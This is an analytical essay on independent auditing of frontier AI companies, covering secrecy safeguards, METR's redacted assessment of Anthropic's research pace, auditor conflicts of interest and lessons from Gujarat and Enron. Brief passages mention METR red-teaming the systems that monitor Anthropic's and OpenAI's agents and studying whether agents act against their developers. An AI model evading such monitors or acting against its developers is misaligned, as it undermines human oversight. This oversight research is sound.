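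The simplest safeguard is a secured room on the company's premises. METR's team at Anthropic works in the company's offices, and the lawyers who searched OpenAI's training data used a similar arrangement. Working on site protects well against theft and accidental leaks, since no files need to leave the building. But auditors cannot easily use their own tools there, and the company may be able to see which files they open and so learn what they are investigating.

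Confidentiality agreements are equally common. They deter leaks by allowing the company to sue, but a lawsuit cannot make a training method secret again. A narrow agreement barely limits the audit, but a broad one may lead a cautious evaluator to leave out a warning. California law also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a company in San Francisco can't rely on one to keep a former evaluator from joining a rival. The same is true for its own engineers, who usually know far more than evaluators do.

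A company can also split the work so that no auditor sees everything. One team might examine the training records and another the security of the weights, so somebody who corrupted one team would learn only part of the company's secrets. But auditors can find some faults only by putting two facts together. If a company divides its records at random among *k* teams that may not talk to each other, the chance that any two given facts reach the same team is 1/*k*, or one in four with four teams. Letting the teams share their findings would fix this, but would recreate a group of people who know nearly everything. Anthropic and OpenAI both use several evaluators for different subjects, though probably more for their expertise than for secrecy.

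A protected computing environment isolates a program inside a chip, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. The auditor could put in secret test questions, the company could put in the model's weights, and only the agreed scores would come out, so the company could not train its next model on the questions. Cloud providers already sell this technology, but its use for auditing frontier models is still experimental. The method limits auditors to questions they thought of beforehand, and it is weakest against whoever holds the machine, which in an audit is usually the company. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its secret keys.

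A language model can read users' conversations and give the auditor only a summary. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. It groups conversations by topic and leaves out very small groups so that a reader cannot identify individual users. This protects privacy well and works on a large scale, but it can hide what a safety auditor is looking for. If the system reports only topics raised by at least 50 people, requests from ten people for help with a pathogen will not appear.

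Cryptographic proofs could protect the weights most completely. The company would publish a fingerprint of its weights, which commits it to one model. It could then prove that this model, and not a safer substitute, produced each answer the auditor received, without revealing the weights. The proof would not show that the model is safe or let the auditor look inside it. Such proofs are still at the research stage for frontier models. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang described in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would take about a month to prove 3,000 answers, and frontier models are much larger.

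For now, companies protect their secrets from evaluators mainly with the same laptops, offices and contracts that they use for employees. These measures are probably adequate for a team of six but would be harder to rely on with hundreds of auditors, where the experimental methods could be most useful.

### The negotiations over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought more control. Its sources for this are two anonymous people familiar with the talks, but the companies' own replies confirmed that they wanted to remove at least some material.

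One source described two measures under discussion to stop embedded staff from taking secrets to rivals. Under one, company employees would watch the evaluators work. This might discourage someone from copying files, but it would also discourage an engineer from telling an evaluator that a manager had ignored a warning. It would conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators can talk to staff privately.

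The other measure would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would worsen the shortage of evaluators and make it harder to compare companies. METR agreed in November to work at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it evidently did not have to accept an organisation-wide ban.

Neither measure deals with the harder problem that the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

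### The terms that Anthropic and METR published

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day after the Reuters article appeared, and Anthropic published its own terms a day later. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic does keep a contractual right to redact material from an evaluator's report before publication, and it describes the redactions it can require as narrow. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

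In return, METR has the right to disclose whether the company removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This matters because a company that could redact in secret could turn an alarming report into a bland one without anybody noticing, whereas open redactions at least arouse suspicion.

It is less clear how narrow the redaction right is in practice. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which would cover nearly everything METR had gone to examine. That work began in August, so it may have fallen under an earlier agreement. But if the right is still that broad, only Anthropic's restraint keeps the redactions narrow.

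Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between how well a company and its evaluators understand the company's systems. If it does this without letting evaluators publish their evidence, a similar gap will open between the evaluators and everyone else.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of these arrangements. The speedup matters because AI that helps build better AI could improve too fast for people to keep it safe.

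METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

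Anthropic showed METR figures on each main stage of training, the computing power it used for each, the test scores of unreleased models and its forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

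METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025.

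| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The lowest of these figures would mean that little had changed. METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

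METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

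Access to the company's data made a difference here. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

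### What readers must take on trust

Because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". This is a little too harsh, since the figures in the table above are evidence, though they are the weaker part of METR's case.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions, so a reader can learn that METR relied on something hidden and roughly what it concerned. However, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without giving away the secret.

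Such a table prevents a company from hiding that it removed something important, but it cannot show how strongly the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's pace has risen by at least half, and the published evidence is three times as likely to appear if the pace has risen that much as if it has not. The reader should then be 75 per cent confident that it has. If the withheld evidence is independent and favours the same conclusion by a factor of five, someone who had seen all the evidence could be about 94 per cent confident. A reader who sees only the published evidence can reach that confidence only by trusting METR.

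Readers have to trust that METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, although much of it was ambiguous, and that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data. METR's staff could check some of this by comparing documents with interviews, but their team was too small to examine everything.

The forecast requires the most trust from readers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Lawmakers deciding how urgently to act would probably want to check that analysis more than any other part of the report.

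Anthropic's decision to let METR publish such an alarming conclusion is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Amodei was also already arguing for legislation on the ground that progress is accelerating. A better test of the redaction right would be whether Anthropic allowed METR to publish a finding that embarrassed the company and helped neither the share sale nor the argument for legislation.

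### Whether the evidence would help rivals

Anthropic's fear that the evidence would speed up its rivals is plausible, since even a hint that an expensive method works could save them months of experiments. But this fear justifies withholding some kinds of evidence much better than others, depending on whether a rival's engineers would do anything differently after reading it. They might well do so after seeing how much computing power Anthropic devotes to each stage of training. They would learn much less from a survey in which employees estimated how many hours AI saves them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind.

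*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the report or the missing information. White repeated Anthropic's general reason for the redactions without explaining individual ones, but conceded that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

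The public has a strong interest in checking this conclusion. Amodei's critics already suspect that the laws he wants would protect Anthropic's lead. Asking lawmakers to act on evidence that only Anthropic and its chosen evaluator have seen will do little to reduce that suspicion.

Heavy redaction can sometimes be avoided, however. In the spring of 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside four companies might act against their developers' wishes. It reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR has also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from another organisation. In both cases METR could tell the public that it had found new weaknesses, because people can understand that a monitoring system has weaknesses without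 knowing what they are. A conclusion about the pace of a company's research is much harder to separate from the details of that research.

### Expiry dates, second readers and confidential copies

One remedy is to make redactions expire. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants a time limit on a company's redaction process, but that mainly stops the company from delaying a report. A separate limit on how long material stays hidden would eventually let outsiders check the report. Training secrets lose value quickly in an industry where a company may release a major model about every 110 days. Six months might be a sensible starting point, with an extension only if the company gives a specific reason for each item. Some details, such as an unfixed security flaw, would need to stay secret for longer. The main weakness is that the evidence may come too late. METR's forecast concerns the next year,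 so evidence hidden for two years would come out after the forecast period had ended.

A second reader could check the redactions immediately. METR has done this for documents that Anthropic wrote. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received versions with and without redactions from Anthropic and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) also read the full version of a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope. In November 2026, however, METR wrote the report and Anthropic redacted it, so METR could hardly provide an independent check on its own reading of the evidence.

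Another evaluator, or a panel of scientists with no stake in the result, could fill this gap. They would read the whole report at Anthropic's offices, then publish their judgment on whether the redactions fit the company's stated reason and whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Only a few more people would learn the secrets. The review would take much less work than the original assessment, since the reviewers would not need to repeat its eleven weeks of work. But reviewers who saw only METR's report could not discover data that METR had never received.

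Companies would probably find it easiest to give the unredacted report to their own boards, because directors already have a duty to protect company secrets. The report could help the board manage the company, but outsiders would gain little, since directors seldom contradict their company in public, especially just before it sells shares.

A stronger remedy would be to send the report to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would require for verifiers' reports. American freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets, so the regulator would not have to release a confidential report on request. The regulator would still need experts who could understand the report, and enough independence to say so if the evidence did not support the published conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report. That would not require a new law, though politicians may be less careful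 with secrets than a specialist agency.

The British committee is now testing this remedy. In a reply to White on 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material but argued that it could still show the report to MPs in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it has few practical ways to punish a company that refuses.

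Anthropic could reasonably worry that the committee would leak the report or misunderstand it. It could address both concerns by offering the report to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has technical staff, already works with Anthropic on model safety, and could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions are sound. If Anthropic also refused to let the institute read the report, the danger of helping rivals would be a much less convincing explanation for withholding it.

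## Whether auditors chosen by the company can be independent

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the auditor's judgement, which is harder when the company chose the auditor and decides whether to invite it back. Ough (2026) described evaluators' existing work with the leading companies as limited, precarious and often remote in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* An evaluator in that position can lose future work by reporting problems.

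Let *V* be the value to an auditor of future work for a company, and *d* the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, and *L* what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor who cared only about money would report the bad news when

*q* × *L* > *d* × *V*.

Suppose an auditor's future work for a company is worth $3 million, and a harsh report makes renewal 30 percentage points less likely. Reporting honestly when the findings are bad then costs the auditor $900,000 on average. If being caught softening the report would cost $10 million, honesty pays only when the chance of being caught is above 9 per cent. Confidentiality keeps that chance low, because few outsiders can check how the auditor interpreted the evidence.

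Very few auditors would knowingly lie to keep a client. They are more likely to drop a line of questioning that irritates the client, or to rate a fault "moderate" when the evidence could equally support "serious".

Even honest auditors can mislead the public if the company can learn their views before choosing one. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20 per cent chance of judging a real fault to be minor and passing the company. An auditor picked at random would pass it 20 per cent of the time. If the company can consult all five before hiring one, it has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one who would pass it.

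### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for audits that could cost 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

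Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, 240 plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
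- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors that this might happen.

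| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59 per cent above it. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution for the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. This is encouraging, because some psychologists have argued that auditors closely involved with a client cannot be impartial.

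Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the effect to as little as 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

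The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could adopt much of this without a law. They could let an outside body assign their auditors, pay into a common fund, and admit a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests.

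But a regulator would have to stop a company from leaving the scheme after a bad report. The plants also had reason to fear truthful audits, since Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. If nobody can impose comparable penalties on an AI company, truthful audits may change its behaviour less.

Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than resampling a chimney, where a second technician should get a similar reading. Two good teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so bonuses for accuracy would work best for questions with definite answers, such as who can copy the model's weights.

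For harder questions, a supervisor could test the auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that recommends secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. At an AI company, the supervisor might add an unauthorised account with access to the weights, or a record of a manager overruling a failed test. An auditor who missed several of these faults would deserve less trust on everything else. The supervisor would have to keep the faults secret from most of the company's staff, who might tip off an auditor they liked.

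### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Professional standards and a strong reputation did not protect Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from this conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron employed many former Andersen accountants. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the following year.

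The large accounting firms were already reviewing each other's work when Enron went bankrupt. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and found Andersen's quality control system adequate. This is a discouraging precedent for Musk's idea that rival AI companies should test each other's models.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and let it inspect and discipline auditors. Compulsory fees, mainly from listed companies, pay for the board. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. An audit firm generally cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor.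 Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Research since then suggests that the board has helped. Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, apparently because investors trusted the figures more. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms, and that those who left tended to be of lower quality. Losing auditors on a similar scale would do more harm in AI, where they are already scarce.

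The improvement is incomplete. In 2023 the board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, although they pick many risky ones. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors would examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Supervising auditors seems to reduce the conflict of interest without removing it, and the supervisor's own staff can have conflicts of interest too.

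### Who pays the AI evaluators

The main AI evaluators have different sources of income. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from frontier companies' employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, METR's founder said it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months in 2026, so no AI company could bankrupt it by withdrawing support.

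METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models. If 25 researchers each used a hypothetical $200 worth a day, the gift would be worth $1.25 million over a year of 250 working days. METR could probably afford to pay for that itself.

Access to the companies is more valuable, because donors cannot give METR access to Anthropic's unreleased models. If a company excluded METR, it would lose the material for its most important reports. So although METR has removed most of the financial conflict, *V* is still large, because METR's purpose is to find out what happens inside these companies.

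Apollo Research normally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Payment lets evaluators compete for staff without relying on donors. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. It refuses other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, as well as any payment that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules keep the fee for the current job from depending on the result, but a company that dislikes the result can still decline to hire Apollo again.

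Accenture has the closest commercial ties. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. That is at least $200 million a year, which is small beside Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. The bigger concern is Accenture's main business of helping other companies use AI. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude, so a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. American rules would probably stop an accounting firm with such a relationship from auditing Anthropic's accounts.

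Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this test, but whether it meets the operational part is debatable because it relies on the company for access. It is doubtful that Accenture meets either part. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

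### Friends, former colleagues and effective altruists

Auditors can be tied to AI companies through staff moves and family as well as money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organisation, but the marriage could still create a conflict of interest in later work.

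Staff who move from a company to an evaluator bring knowledge that outsiders can hardly get elsewhere. They may also bring shares, friendships and a habit of seeing problems as the company does. Movement the other way can be worse, because an evaluator who hopes for a highly paid job at a company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. These periods would help but would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

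*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules, under which living with or dating someone at the client would normally be a conflict. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

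Gyges is right that friendship can bias judgement, and disclosure does not remove the bias. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator beholden to the company would be less likely to do. His point about authority is stronger, and only a legal right of access would fully answer it.

Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a grave threat to humanity, and the movement has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Critics fear that these evaluators will exaggerate dangers to support laws they already want. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies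 are well suited to evaluating models.

That reply explains why the ties exist but doesn't show that they are harmless. The ties could push an evaluator towards alarm about AI in general and towards leniency with a company whose staff share its outlook. These biases would not reliably cancel out. An evaluator and a company that both expect rapid progress and favour regulation have little reason to challenge a finding that supports those views. Having a sceptic of AI risk check the evidence would be a better safeguard than excluding everyone connected with the movement, because exclusion would remove many of the people able to do the work.

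### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

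The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

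Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who gives an evaluator secrets the evaluator has no right to see. OpenAI agreed to a new assessment by METR in November, so it was evidently not trying to exclude METR.

The dismissals could still make other employees less candid. An engineer who would forfeit $5 million in shares if dismissed, and who had a 2 per cent chance of being dismissed for saying too much, would face an expected loss of $100,000 from speaking freely. If employees don't know which disclosures could get them dismissed, cautious ones will withhold even information they are allowed to share.

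Existing protections do not fit this situation well. California's SB 53 covers reports to officials and certain people within the company, but does not mention outside evaluators. In their 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former AI company employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions cover private conversations with staff and retaliation against evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. In finance, Sarbanes-Oxley makes it illegal for a listed company's executives to coerce or mislead its auditor.

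Contracts could fill part of the gap fairly soon. They could state what employees may discuss with the evaluator and require the company to tell the evaluator when it disciplines anyone over those conversations. The evaluator could then ask why and publish a warning if the company refused to explain.

### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

The alternatives to payment by the audited company remove some conflicts and create others.

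| Arrangement | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | No company could stop its own auditor's pay | The whole industry may prefer lenient auditors, and a large contributor could leave |
| Assignment by a third party | Companies could not shop for a favourable auditor | Whoever decides which auditors qualify has great power, and few have the right skills |
| Insurers | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk | Policies cover only a small part of the worst losses |
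| Philanthropy | Auditors need no money from companies | Donors have their own beliefs and interests, and cannot guarantee access |
| Public money | Auditors could have steady funding and legal powers | Politicians may cut the budget or interfere |

A pooled fund could be cheap. At the minimum price, AAL-2 audits of five leading companies would cost $6 million, including an extra 20% for rechecks. The $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture would pay for more than 30 rounds of these audits. But if the companies run the fund together, they may all be content with weak audits. The accounting board's compulsory fees avoid part of this problem, because a company that dislikes the inspectors cannot stop paying.

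An outside body could assign auditors regardless of who pays them, but purely random assignment would be risky because a team that is excellent on computer security may know little about biological weapons. The body could draw lots among the qualified teams for each subject, but with only two or three teams, a company could often guess which one was coming.

Insurers have made some technologies safer. From the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, because it had to pay if they exploded. But if an insurer's policy paid at most $500 million and an AI disaster cost $50 billion, the insurer would bear 1 per cent of the loss, so it would have good reason to inspect for ordinary failures but much less reason to pay for an expensive search for catastrophic ones. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Underwriting Company, want governments to settle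 whether insurers may exclude AI risks and to require AI companies that sell to them to carry explicit coverage.

Philanthropy has made METR possible, but a donor who believes that AI is about to cause a catastrophe may favour evaluators who agree, and a donor with shares in an AI company may favour evaluators who doubt it. Public funding avoids both problems but exposes evaluators to the political pressures that already trouble the American testing centre.

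On present evidence, a compulsory fund combined with independent assignment and random rechecks looks best, because it is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat audits, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would tolerate paying for strict auditors. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging a frontier model.

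### A trial that could settle the choice

There are too few frontier companies to randomise whole companies between auditing systems, but researchers could randomise individual claims. For example, five companies could each offer 40 specific claims, such as who can access the weights or whether a promised test took place. The company would choose the auditor for half of the 200 claims, and an outside body would choose for the other half. The company would pay for half of the audits in each group, and a common fund would pay for the rest. This would separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.

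Another team would then recheck every claim, some of which would contain planted faults. Rechecking only a fifth would give too small a sample. If false passes were as common as in Gujarat, the team might find six in 20 rechecks when the company chose the auditor and one in 20 when the auditor was assigned independently, a difference that could be due to chance. With 100 rechecks under each arrangement, it might find 29 and five, and chance would almost certainly not explain that difference. As in Gujarat, the same auditors should work under each arrangement, so that differences in skill do not affect the result.

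If auditors chosen by companies found as many faults as assigned ones, there would be little reason to take the choice away from companies, and reformers could concentrate on access and publication. If company-chosen auditors missed many more faults regardless of who paid them, assignment would matter most. If payment from the fund made the bigger difference, companies could perhaps keep choosing their auditors as long as they stopped paying them directly. Auditors behave better when they know they are being studied, so the trial would probably understate the temptation to be lenient. Even a modest gap between the groups would therefore be a reason to change the system.

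## How an outsider can tell accountability from its appearance

Passing an audit is a good reason to trust a company only if a company that had broken its promises would probably have failed. An outsider therefore needs to know how often such an audit catches a company that is cheating, and an announcement that only names the auditor and reports a pass doesn't include this information.

### What a pass is worth

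Let *k* be the share of companies that keep their promises, *a* the chance that one of these companies passes an audit, and *b* the chance that a promise-breaker passes it. After a pass, the chance that the company kept its promises is

*k* × *a* ÷ (*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *b*).

If promise-breakers pass as often as everyone else, *a* equals *b* and the result is simply *k*, so the outsider has learned nothing.

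Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 companies, 700 keep their promises, and 95 per cent of those (665) pass an audit. If the audit is shallow, 85 per cent of the 300 promise-breakers (255) pass too. An outsider who hears that a company passed should be 72 per cent confident that it kept its promises, barely more than the 70 per cent before the audit. If the audit is deep and only 30 per cent of promise-breakers (90) pass, the outsider should be 88 per cent confident.

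Much of this gain disappears if companies can hide failed audits. Suppose each company may commission three independent deep audits and publish only a pass. Almost every honest company will get at least one pass, but so will 66 per cent of the promise-breakers, since each has a 1 − 0.7³ chance of passing at least one audit. Confidence that a company with a published pass is honest falls back to 78 per cent. If outsiders could see that the company had failed the other two audits, their confidence should be only about 4 per cent.

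Real auditors often read the same documents and use similar methods, so they tend to miss the same faults. Extra audits would therefore help a company that breaks its promises somewhat less than this. A public list of audits, with each entry made before the work starts, would be a better protection because readers could count the audits whose results were never published. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

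Nobody has measured how often auditors of frontier AI companies miss faults. Planting faults and counting how many the auditors find would give an estimate, but for now outsiders have to guess from the terms on which the auditor worked. Many evaluators' reports have no pass mark, and in those cases an outsider can ask how different the report would have been if the company had behaved badly.

### What a refusal reveals

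A refusal to be audited is informative if promise-breakers refuse much more often than honest companies. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a well-qualified team offers a free audit on the company's own computers, and that 10 per cent of honest companies and 60 per cent of promise-breakers decline. If a company declines, an outsider's confidence that it is honest should fall from 70 to 28 per cent. But if the auditors want their own copy of the model's weights and have poor security, perhaps 80 per cent of honest companies and 90 per cent of promise-breakers would decline, and confidence should fall only to 67 per cent.

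When a company refuses an audit, an outsider should find out what terms it turned down and whether similar companies accepted them. A refusal means little if the company had already admitted a comparable auditor. It means more if the company had publicly promised to accept an audit, or if it will allow an audit of everything except the subject its critics are worried about.

Silence is harder to interpret because outsiders may not know whether a company was audited. If everyone knew that all 1,000 companies had undergone one deep audit, confidence in a company that published no result should be about 14 per cent. If outsiders knew only that a randomly chosen half of the companies had been audited, the figure would be 59 per cent. A company with a bad result benefits from this uncertainty, so it matters whether a company can leave an audit without outsiders finding out.

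### Six questions to ask

An outsider usually cannot repeat an audit, but can often find out enough about its terms to answer these questions:

1. Who set the scope? A company that chooses the questions can leave out the one it would fail.
2. What access did the auditor get? The useful comparison is with what the claim requires. Six days with the test logs may be plenty for one claim and hopeless for another.
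3. Who could edit the report or stop its publication? If the company could, readers need to know whether it did.
4. Have bad findings appeared? Published criticism of a company shows that criticism can get through. An unbroken run of good reports could come from an excellent company or a lenient auditor.
5. Did anyone recheck the work? A second team might catch mistakes by the auditor as well as the company.
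6. What did the company have to do afterwards? A finding that costs the company nothing gives it little reason to change.

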